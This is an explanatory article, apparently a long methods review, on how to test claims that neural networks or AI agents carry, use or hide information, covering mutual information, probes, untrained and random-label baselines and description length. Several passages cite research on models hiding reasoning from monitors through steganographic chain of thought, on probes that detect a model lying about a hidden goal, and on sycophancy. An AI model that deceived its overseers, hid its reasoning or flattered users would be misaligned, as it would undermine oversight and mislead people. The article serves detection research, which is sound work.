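# Testing claims that AI models hide or transmit information: baselines, bottlenecks, recoding and description length

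## What it takes to show that a signal carries information

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and uses the last of them to produce an output such as a word or an action. Interpretability researchers want to know what information the numbers inside a network carry. Others ask the same about the signals that artificial agents develop among themselves, or about the reasoning that language models write before they answer. The method is much the same in each field. Researchers try to predict some property from a signal, and conclude from their success or failure what the signal contains.

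Making a successful prediction from a signal is easier than explaining why it succeeded. The success may come from the skill of the predictor or from information that anyone could have found in the input, and deciding between these explanations requires some theory.

### Three kinds of claim

Claims about the inside of a network concern its representation, meaning the numbers (activations) it computes for a given input. Researchers read a representation with a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from those numbers. For example, they might feed a language model a few thousand statements, some true and some false, record the activations at one layer, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier also works on new statements, they may say that the model represents truth. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists truthfulness, parse trees and facts about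 the world among the properties that researchers have read this way.

Claims about codes concern messages, meaning any output that one model, or one step of a model, passes to another, from a single symbol to a page of reasoning. In a typical experiment, a sender network receives a picture and emits symbols, a receiver network uses the symbols to pick out the right picture, and both are rewarded when it succeeds. Nobody assigns the symbols a meaning beforehand. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a game by Havrylov and Titov in which the agents' "word" for pizza was 5261 2250 5211. The first number corresponded to food, the second to baked food and the third to pizza.

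The third kind of claim is about chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. The worry is steganography, which means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a passage of strangely worded reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model. The paper leaves open whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning, meaning chain of thought that helps the model through content an outside reader cannot understand.

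All three claims have the form "this signal carries information about that property", and the standard measure of such a relation is Claude Shannon's mutual information.

### Mutual information, and why it settles so little

Start with uncertainty. The entropy of a property Y, in bits, is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible values of Y. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely labels has 3 bits. Write H(Y | X) for the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once someone knows the signal X. Mutual information is the reduction:

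I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Suppose X is a copy of the coin flip that is wrong one time in ten, at random. Seeing X leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the flip, so X carries about 0.53 bits, little more than half the information, even though it matches the flip 90% of the time. A copy that is wrong half the time, at random, carries no information. A copy that is always wrong carries the full bit, because anyone who knows this can reverse it.

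Relabelling therefore costs nothing, and the general rule behind this is the data processing inequality. If f is any computation on the signal alone, then

I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

In lecture notes for a Duke University course, Xie summarizes the theorem as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". Processing can remove information about Y but cannot add any.

For an invertible f the two sides are equal, and the proof takes one line. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* applies the inequality twice, once for the step from X to f(X) and once for the step back:

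I(X; Y) ≥ I(f(X); Y) ≥ I(f⁻¹(f(X)); Y) = I(X; Y).

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so nothing in between can be smaller. Any recoding that is reversible in principle therefore leaves mutual information unchanged.

This limits what measuring mutual information can show about a network. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) considers BERT, a language model from Google, and assumes that no two words in context ever receive the same representation. The assumption is mild, since the representations are long vectors of real numbers (the argument ignores rounding). It follows, without any experiment, that BERT is an invertible recoding of the sentence and that its activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a cruder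 example, in which each sentence is replaced by a unique number. These numbers are useless to nearly everyone, but they have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representations do.

The claim that a signal contains information about its input is often true but uninformative. It is worth testing only when many inputs produce the same signal, for example when a sender has to choose one symbol from a small alphabet.

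### Usable information

Mutual information does not account for the computation a reader needs to extract the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted encrypted messages. The messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans by Shannon's measure, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are noise to an analyst without the key or the computing power. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a stated class of readers, written V.

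Each reader in the class takes a signal and gives a probability to every possible value of Y. Its log loss is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the correct value: zero for a confident right answer, 1 bit for a fifty-fifty guess, and without limit for a confident mistake. Usable information, or V-information, is the best average log loss that the class can reach without the signal, minus the best it can reach with it:

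Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X).

Xu and colleagues impose one condition, that a reader may always ignore the signal. This keeps usable information from falling below zero. If the class contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

The data processing inequality has no counterpart for restricted classes, so processing a signal can increase its usable information. For example, decrypting a message raises its usable information for people who read plain text, even though the encrypted message already determined the content. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this does not contradict the theorem, because the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

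Two random bits are enough to show the whole effect. Let a and b be independent fair coin flips, and let a XOR b be 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree.

| a | b | a XOR b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pairs (a, b) and (a XOR b, b) are recodings of each other, since taking the XOR of the two entries in the second pair returns a. Both pairs have exactly 1 bit of mutual information with a.

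Now suppose the reader is linear. It multiplies each entry by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts this score into a probability that a is 1. Without any signal, its best guess is fifty-fifty, a loss of 1 bit. Given (a, b), it can use a weight of 10 on the first entry, a weight of 0 on the second, and a constant of −5. The score is then 5 when a is 1 and −5 when a is 0. The right answer receives a probability of about 0.993, for a loss of about 0.01 bits, and scaling up the weight and the constant together brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The usable information is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

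Given (a XOR b, b), the same reader is stuck. It needs high scores for the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1), where a is 1, and low scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1), where a is 0. But a linear score always satisfies

score(1, 0) + score(0, 1) = score(0, 0) + score(1, 1),

so any gain on one side costs at least as much on the other. The best the reader can do is to answer fifty-fifty every time. Its loss stays at 1 bit and the usable information is 0. XOR appears in teaching material from Bar-Ilan University (2023) as an example of a function that no linear or log-linear model can represent. If the reader may also use the product of the two entries as an input, it recovers the full bit.

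Whether a signal carries usable information depends on the score as well as the reader. On the scrambled pair, a linear rule that answers 1 unless both entries are 0 is right in three rows out of four. The signal therefore raises a linear reader's accuracy 25 percentage points above guessing but does not improve its log loss. Anwar and colleagues extend the definition so that an experimenter can replace log loss with accuracy or any other measure of success. This flexibility is useful, but it means that a claim such as "the signal carries no usable information" is incomplete unless it specifies both the readers and the score.

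A decomposition by Zhu and Rudzicz, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) summarises, shows where the missing bit went:

reader's log loss = H(Y) − I(X; Y) + reader's error,

where the error measures how far the reader's probabilities are from the true ones. For the scrambled pair this reads 1 = 1 − 1 + 1, and for the plain pair 0 = 1 − 1 + 0. An invertible recoding can change only the last term. When two such recodings give a probe different losses, the difference lies entirely in how well the probe copes with the format.

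Researchers disagree about what to do with that term. Pimentel and colleagues treat it as estimation error to be minimized, so they recommend the strongest probe one can train. On their view, there is no difference between a probe that learns a task and a representation that encodes it. Hewitt and colleagues accept the mathematics but conclude that mutual information was the wrong quantity to estimate. They treat the class of readers as a hypothesis about the form in which a network stores a property. The second view seems more useful for testing claims about networks, because the first, taken to its limit, gives an answer that was known before the probe existed. Pimentel and colleagues come close to conceding this when they ask for future work on how easily a reader can extract information, though they say they know of no settled way to define ease of extraction.

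The choice of class also affects how accurately usable information can be estimated from a finite sample. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the richness of the class. Mutual information between high-dimensional signals has no comparably reliable estimator. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also makes information depend on the reader, by limiting the observer's computing time. It shows that the output of a good pseudorandom generator is almost as unpredictable to such an observer as true noise, even though a short seed fully determines it.

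### Five claims of rising strength

"The model's activations contain X" and "the agents talk about X" can each mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

1. The information is present: the signal has some mutual information with the property.
2. A limited reader can extract it: usable information is above zero for a stated class of readers.
3. It exceeds a baseline: the signal gives those readers something that a cheaper source does not.
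4. Something downstream uses it: removing or changing the information changes what the model, or the agent that receives the message, goes on to do.
5. An observer without the code cannot read it: the signal helps its intended reader more than it helps a comparable reader who lacks the code.

Probing experiments usually report accuracy on fresh data, which supports only a claim of extraction. Even that accuracy can reflect the probe more than the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves all the information in its input, so they also train their probes on control tasks with randomly assigned labels. When a linear probe finds nothing, this shows only that the property is not linearly readable at the place probed, as *Excess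 Separability* (2026) notes. The scrambled pair above is a case where the whole bit is present even though a linear probe finds nothing.

To measure what a signal adds to a baseline, Hewitt and colleagues run the reader once with the baseline alone and once with the baseline and the signal together, then compare the scores. Scoring the signal and the baseline separately and subtracting can give a misleading result, which they illustrate with part of speech. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a word's identity already predicts its part of speech well. On its own, a representation that encodes only the exceptions would predict worse than word identity does. Subtraction would then give a negative number, although the representation holds exactly the information that word identity lacks.

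Reading information from a signal does not show that anything uses it, because use is a matter of cause and effect. A network may compute a property and then do nothing with it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that the presence of information in a network does not by itself justify conclusions about how the network works. Similarly, Lazaridou and Baroni observe that a receiving agent may ignore a sender's messages, however informative they are. To show use, an experimenter has to intervene, for instance by deleting the information and checking whether behaviour changes.

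The steps from presence to use also don't form a strict sequence. A network can use information that a linear probe fails to extract, because its later layers are usually more powerful decoders than the probe.

Showing that a message is hidden requires comparing a reader who can decode it with one who can't. Suppose a and b are independent fair bits and a sender transmits only a XOR b. Someone who sees only the message learns nothing about a, even with unlimited computing power, while someone who already has b can use it as a key to recover a completely. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) treats XOR as the canonical case of information that exists only in a combination, since the pair gives 1 bit about the target and each member alone gives 0. In other cases, the outsider lacks computing power or doesn't know the language. Anwar and colleagues mention a message in French,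 which is useless to readers who know only English. Nobody would call French a hidden code, so a claim of concealment has to specify the observer and explain why that observer's failure to read the message matters. Their steganographic gap measures how much more a message benefits a reader who may know the code than a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't.

Several controls help show which of these claims an experiment supports. A bottleneck limits how many bits can pass through a channel or representation, and so limits how much information any reader could get from it. Recoding rewrites the signal by a fixed or random rule, such as permuting symbols or paraphrasing text, to test whether a result depends on the signal's content or its particular form. Description length counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits that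 go into learning the probe, so a representation scores worse when the probe has to learn much of the task itself.

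## Baselines for a probe: the input alone, an untrained network, random labels

A probe's accuracy means little unless we know how well a similar probe would do without the trained network. Some of the accuracy may come from information that is easy to read from the input, some from the way any network of that design mixes its inputs, and some from what the probe memorized during its own training. Three comparisons separate these sources, each replacing one part of the experiment and keeping the rest the same.

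| Ingredient | Replacement | What a high score then shows |
|---|---|---|
| The activations | The input itself, or a simple summary of it | The property was easy to predict without the network |
| The trained network | A copy with random weights | The result did not depend on training |
| The true labels | One random label for each distinct word | The probe can score well by memorizing |

The input comes first because it is the cheapest to test, and many claims go no further.

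### The input alone

BERT's activations cannot hold more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does, so no probing result can show that BERT added any. A probe can only show that the activations hold more information than some reduced version of the input, or that they hold the information in a more usable form than the input does.

Pimentel and colleagues take the first route. They define a control function c that discards part of a representation R, and measure the gain in information about a label T, such as a word's part of speech:

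G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

The control function keeps the word's identity and discards the rest of the sentence, so the gain measures how much the context helps. In English, part of speech has an entropy of 3.61 bits. A probe that sees only a fastText vector, which is a fixed list of numbers for each word, leaves 0.39 bits of uncertainty, while a probe on multilingual BERT leaves 0.23. The gain is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. Across eleven languages, the gain was positive in only five and never exceeded 9%. Dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, depend more on context. For these labels, the gain was positive in every language but was at most 12%.

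Six of the eleven part-of-speech gains were negative. In Turkish, for example, the fastText probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the BERT probe left 0.36. True mutual information cannot produce a negative gain here, because BERT's representation also identifies the word. The negative values arise because the probes learn from limited data. A perfect probe would avoid them, but its gain would equal the information about part of speech that the sentence provides beyond the word itself. That quantity is a property of the language, and Pimentel and colleagues accept that it would reveal nothing about BERT.

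Hewitt and colleagues keep the idea of a baseline but measure usable information. Write B for the baseline, φ(X) for the representation of an input X, and Y for the property. Conditional probing estimates

Iᵥ(φ(X) → Y | B) = Hᵥ(Y | B) − Hᵥ(Y | B, φ(X)).

The first term is the lowest average log loss that probes in the class V can reach from the baseline alone, and the second is the lowest they can reach when the representation is added. In practice, the experimenter pads the baseline with zeros in the first case so that both probes have inputs of the same length.

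A numerical version of the earlier part-of-speech example shows how much this can differ from scoring the two signals separately. Suppose half the words in a text are nouns and half are verbs, and each word's usual part of speech is right nine times in ten. The baseline B gives the usual part of speech. The representation is 0 when B is right. When B is wrong, it is +1 if the word is a noun and −1 if it is a verb.

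- From the baseline alone, a linear reader has 0.47 bits of uncertainty left, so B provides 0.53 bits.
- From the representation alone, the reader learns the answer for one word in ten and guesses the rest, so it gains 0.1 bits.
- Subtracting the separate scores gives 0.10 − 0.53 = −0.43 bits.
- With both signals, a linear reader can bring its loss as close to zero as it likes, by giving the representation more than twice the weight of the baseline. Conditional probing therefore gives 0.47 − 0 = 0.47 bits.

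The effect also appeared in ELMo, a 2018 language model with a layer of word vectors followed by two contextual layers. Earlier studies had found more grammatical information in the first contextual layer than in the second. With the word vectors as the baseline, subtraction gave 0.20 bits about part of speech for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the gap, because the second layer had lost some information that the word vectors still contained. For sentiment, conditioning on the word vectors made almost no difference.

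### Classifiers that see only the text

Recent probing work focuses less on grammar than on whether a model is lying or contains information it does not reveal. The natural baseline for these questions is a classifier that uses only the visible text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both a constant guess of the most common answer and a classifier trained on the question text. That classifier uses TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give less weight to words found in many documents.

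The paper reports the probe's best score minus that of the stronger baseline. Because this again subtracts separate scores, it can undervalue a probe that complements the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an alternative called the black-to-white boost, which measures how much a monitor improves when it is also given the probe's scores. This amounts to conditional probing with the monitor as the reader.

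A simple text classifier can score almost as well as a probe. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared probes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with a TF-IDF classifier on the model's responses. It measured both by AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Google's Gemma-3-12B, the text classifier reached 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions, 0.01 to 0.03 below the probe. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.03 to 0.08 below the probe. The Gemma result gives very little reason to think that the probe detected anything beyond the wording.

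A fuller test concerns hidden knowledge, which *Inside-Out* (2025) defines as a case where a score computed from a model's internals ranks candidate answers clearly better than any score computed from its observable token probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked how much of the apparent gap requires internal access. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether a conclusion followed from the premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and one edit, usually a negation, made the other half invalid. The model answered YES every time.

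They then compared several ways to recover the right answer. Each probe faced argument structures that were absent from its training data.

| Source of the prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 0.500 |
| A separate text encoder | 0.642 |
| Word overlap | 0.759 |
| The model's output scores for YES and NO | 0.887 |
| A linear probe on the activations | 0.964 |

The probe clearly beat both text baselines. It also reached 0.897 on invalid conclusions that used essentially the same words as the valid ones, so it was not just recognizing suspicious vocabulary. But most of its advantage over the model's answers was already present in the output. A model scores every candidate word before picking one, and here the difference between the YES and NO scores ranked the conclusions well without a probe. The difference favoured YES in every case, but shifting the decision threshold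 by one constant raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's lead over the output scores was 0.076 in this model and 0.008 in an 8-billion-parameter version.

A probe on a different model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, reached 0.990 on the same problems. The text evidently contains enough information for a good enough model to determine the answer, and word overlap is a weak way to extract it. Beating a word-overlap baseline therefore shows that the small model did some useful logical work, but not that it held information unavailable to outsiders. The strength of a text-only baseline depends on how well the method interprets the text, so a claim about private knowledge needs a comparison with a strong model that reads the same text.

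Villuri and colleagues also tested the more common setting, in which a model writes its answer freely and a probe predicts whether the answer is correct. Ten simple features of the visible answer matched or beat the probes on new kinds of problems. Earlier claims of hidden knowledge from this setting are hard to accept without such a comparison.

Experimenters can avoid the problem by making the text uninformative. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have that goal, so only that model was lying. With the reasoning removed, the two models' transcripts had the same structure. A probe trained on other examples of falsehood separated their activations with an AUC of 0.995, which no reader could do from the denial alone. The two models were trained separately, so they may differ in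 other ways that affect the probe's score, but this is less of a concern than usual because the probe was not trained on either model.

### An untrained network

The second comparison uses a network with random weights, given the same inputs. Anything a probe decodes from this network comes from the input, the network's design, or what the probe itself learned in training.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, made this comparison with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language processing before transformers. Their probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. For each word, it predicted the part of speech, from 45 possible tags, and the "supertag", one of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. They also varied the amount of labelled data the probe was trained on.

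| Accuracy (%) | Part of speech, all data | Part of speech, 1% of data | Supertags, all data | Supertags, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag for each word | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Untrained LSTM, first layer | 93.7 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 60.9 |
| Trained language model, better layer | 96.9 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 83.9 |

With all the data, the untrained network scored 93.7% on part of speech, only about 3 points behind the trained one, and was about 8 points behind on supertags. Without knowing that the network was untrained, a reader could easily mistake the 93.7% for evidence of grammatical knowledge. With 1% of the data, the untrained network did worse than simply guessing from word identity, and it trailed the trained network by more than 20 points on both tasks.

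Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained network preserved the identities of nearby words in scrambled form, and that the probe memorized which combinations of words went with which tags. To check, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from the activations. Probes on the untrained network did better than probes on any trained one. Training had apparently made grammar easier to extract while losing some detail about the exact words. Testing the untrained network at only one data size would not have revealed this, so the comparison is worth running with both plenty of probe data and very little.

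In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. Its only input was the list of moves in each game. Training reduced the share of its next-move predictions that were illegal from 93.29% to 0.01%. The researchers asked whether its activations also tracked the state of each square on the board (empty, black or white).

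Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes on a random network were wrong 27 to 29% of the time, because such a network preserves some information about past moves. Linear probes on the trained network did little better, with errors of 20 to 23%. At the seventh layer, probes with a hidden layer had an error of 26.2% on the random network and 1.7% on the trained one. The more powerful probe greatly reduced the error only where training had organized the activations, so it is unlikely that the probe computed the board by itself.

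Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation was nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that it was linear under a different labelling. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by whether it was black or white. The accuracy of a linear probe rose from about 75% to 99.6%. The network and the type of probe were the same, so the first linear probe had failed because of the choice of labels.

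Their untrained baseline is less convincing. They report about 34% for a linear probe on a random network, which is roughly chance among three options. But by Li and colleagues' figures, a probe that ignores the activations and always answers "empty" is right about 53% of the time, and their own linear probes on a random network were right more than 70% of the time. The better baseline in the later paper is to guess the most likely colour for each square at each turn, which reached 61.8%. Probes on the trained network do much better than that, so the main finding still holds.

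*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method. Testing whether a network uses the board when it chooses a move requires a separate experiment that changes the activations.

The untrained-network baseline has been most damaging to a newer tool, the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to a concept. To check this at scale, they show a language model passages in which a feature is active and ask it to explain the feature. They then test whether a language model can use the explanation to recognize the words that activate the feature.

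*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and to copies with random weights. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and the test used 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the score curves for the trained and random networks overlapped. Another control gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, which removed even the information about which word it was, and its scores fell to near chance.

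Features from an untrained network may get high explanation scores because a feature that only detects a word is easy to explain. One such feature responded to the word "papers", whether the passage was about sandpaper, student essays or vehicle documents. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different words. In the trained model the spread increased in later layers, while features from the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words even in later layers. The trained network did contain more abstract features, but a network that has learned nothing can also get high explanation scores.

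Other measures separate trained networks from random ones better. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, compared a trained Pythia model of 1 billion parameters with a random one. Probes on the activations were 94% accurate for the trained network and 84% for the random one. Autoencoders for the trained network also did clearly better on most of the tests with labelled data, but only slightly better on automatic explanations. Even so, without the random network for comparison, the 94% probe accuracy would have made training's contribution look much larger than 10 percentage points.

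### Random labels

The third comparison keeps the trained network but replaces the real labels with random ones. Hewitt and Liang build a control task for part-of-speech tagging as follows.

1. Take the 45 tags of the real task.
2. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one tag at random, with each tag as likely as it is in the real data.
3. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, regardless of context. If "dog" draws the tag for adverbs, it is an adverb everywhere.
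4. Train a probe of the same design on the same activations to predict the random tags, and test it on new sentences.
5. Subtract the result from the accuracy on the real task.

The difference is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The random tags have no connection with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and reproducing the tag it learned for that word in training. For words that were not in its training data, it can only guess. Its highest expected score is therefore the share of test words that appeared in training, plus the share it guesses correctly by chance.

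Hewitt and Liang tried several probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 21 points on the meaningless one. Its high accuracy on part of speech is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since the probe could learn almost any assignment of tags to words. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and recovered much of the selectivity. Dropout, a common way to prevent overfitting by randomly switching off units during training, did not help. The large probe's selectivity was 4.1 with dropout.

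Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's two contextual layers. A linear probe for part of speech was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy came from easier access to word identity, which helps to predict part of speech. This agrees with the results of conditional probing.

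Hewitt and Liang also tested an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's learned word vectors. With the large probe, it reached 97.1% accuracy, against 97.0% for ELMo's second layer. Accuracy alone would have given the false impression that the second layer had learned nothing about part of speech. But selectivity was 1.6 for the untrained network and 8.8 for the second layer, so the probe could memorize much more easily from the untrained network's output.

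Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task wrongly penalizes memorization. The ideal solution to the task is a lookup table, and memorizing facts about individual words is a large part of knowing a language, so in their view a probe that is bad at memorizing is a worse probe. This objection is stronger against using selectivity to choose the best probe for every purpose than against using it to interpret a result, because someone reading a 97% score still needs to know whether a lookup table could have produced it.

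A more direct challenge comes from Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*. Hewitt and Liang had said that only the probe itself can learn a control task. If so, its accuracy should not depend on the network underneath. Li, Cotterell and Sachan trained probes on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and on a copy with random weights:

| Network and probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
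|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2, hidden-layer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Trained GPT-2, linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Random GPT-2, hidden-layer probe | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Random GPT-2, linear probe | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

Control accuracy fell by 24 points for the hidden-layer probe and 13 points for the linear one. The trained network was evidently helping the probes with the control task, even though it had no information about that task. It probably did so by making each word's identity easier to read.

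The two controls also gave different results for which method learned the least by itself. Li, Cotterell and Sachan's own method prompts GPT-2 for the label and trains only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens placed before the text. On the random network, it scored 13.14% on part of speech, barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag. By that test, it learned the least of the three methods. On the trained network, however, it reached 74.48% on the control task, and its selectivity of 19.80 was the lowest of the three.

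So the score on a control task depends on the representation as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang's figures already implied this. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy for their linear probe gives control scores of 71.2% on ELMo's first layer, 65.2% on the second and 75.7% on the untrained LSTM. The probe's design stayed the same, and only the representation changed. Their argument about the two layers depends on this variation in control scores.

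Control accuracy measures how well a given probe can memorize labels from a given representation. It is safest for comparing probes on the same representation, because every probe then has access to whatever the network contributes. A difference in selectivity between two networks is harder to interpret, because it depends both on what the networks encode about the property and on how easily a probe can identify the word from their representations.

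The untrained network has a similar weakness, since random weights are not a single standard baseline. For part of speech, a probe with a hidden layer scored about 48% on random GPT-2, 94% on Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM and 97% on the untrained LSTM with learned word vectors. The studies differ in architecture, how long the probes trained and which parts of the network were random. A paper that reports an untrained baseline therefore needs to state what it randomized and how much data the probe received. Random labels and small training sets both test how much a probe has to learn for itself, and description length measures that amount in bits.

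## Description length: counting what a probe has to learn

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. One may find a simple rule within a few hundred examples, while the other needs hundreds of thousands and ends up close to a lookup table. Zhang and Bowman exposed this difference by cutting the probe's training data to 1%, and Hewitt and Liang by shrinking the probe, but both pairs had to choose how far to cut. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) replaced these choices with a single measure, in bits, that accounts for both the probe's errors and the effort of training it.

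### Probing as transmission

Suppose Alice has n representations x₁, …, xₙ and a label for each. Bob has the same representations but no labels, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they have already agreed on a probe p, she can do so in almost exactly

L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

bits. This is the probe's total log loss, so a better probe means a shorter transmission. With no probe at all, they can treat all K labels as equally likely and spend n log₂ K bits, which is the uniform code. Compression is the length of the uniform code divided by the length that Alice achieves.

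In a real experiment, Bob does not have the probe, because Alice trained it on labels he has not seen. The count has to include the bits needed to send him the probe. Otherwise, Alice could store every label in the probe's weights and then send the labels with almost no bits. Description length is the total number of bits needed to send the probe and the labels.

Mutual information still limits how short a code can be, since no code can average fewer than H(Y | X) bits per label. But high mutual information does not guarantee a short code. For example, replacing each sentence with a unique number preserves all the information, but the numbers a probe has seen teach it nothing that helps with new ones.

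### Paying for the weights

The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly. Alice and Bob agree on a distribution α over possible weights before training. Training then produces a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights that need precise values and broad for weights whose exact value hardly matters. The total length is

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β [ Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) ],

where E_β is an average over weights θ drawn from β. The second term is the cost of the labels. The first is the cost of the weights, given by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log₂ β(θ) − log₂ α(θ).

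For example, suppose α makes 1,024 values of a weight equally likely. Specifying the weight exactly takes 10 bits. If any value within a range of 64 works equally well, specifying the range takes only log₂(1,024/64) = 4 bits. Training minimizes the total bits for the weights and labels, so it makes a weight more precise only when this saves more bits on the labels than it adds for the weight. The version that Voita and Titov used also removes units from the probe during training, so the size of the trained probe is also a result.

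### Sending the labels in blocks

The online code, also called the prequential code, avoids sending weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's design, its random starting weights and its training procedure. Alice sends the first block of labels with the uniform code. Both of them train a probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the second block. They then train a new probe on both blocks, use it for the third, and continue until Bob has every label. If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, and θᵢ stands for the weights after training on the first tᵢ labels, the length is

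L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ p_θᵢ(yⱼ | xⱼ),

where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and j runs over the labels in block i + 1.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) points out that Bob can train the final probe himself without receiving any extra bits. The paper also explains that labels are sent in blocks because an exact version would require a new probe for every label. Voita and Titov used eleven blocks. The first held 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubled the total sent.

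An invented example shows what the code measures beyond final accuracy. There are 800 labels from four equally common classes, so the uniform code uses 2 bits per label, or 1,600 bits in all. The blocks end after 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels.

| Labels sent | Bits per label, A | Bits per label, B | Total bits, A | Total bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 200 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 100 | 180 |
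| 201–400 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 100 | 240 |
| 401–800 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100 | 100 |
| All | | | 500 | 720 |

Probes on representations A and B finish with the same loss, so the two would tie in a conventional comparison. But compression is 3.2 for A and 2.2 for B, because the probe on A needed fewer labels to become useful.

Voita and Titov also split the online length into a part for the data and a part for learning. Suppose a probe trained on all 800 labels still has a loss of 0.25 bits per label, with either A or B. Someone who already had that probe could send the labels in 200 bits. The rest of the online length, 300 bits with A and 520 with B, is the part for learning.

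### Real labels and random labels

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, using the real part-of-speech labels and the control task in which every word has a fixed random tag. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, a design Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. Lengths are in thousands of bits, for about 950,000 labels.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%), real / random | Variational code, real / random | Online code, real / random |
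|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
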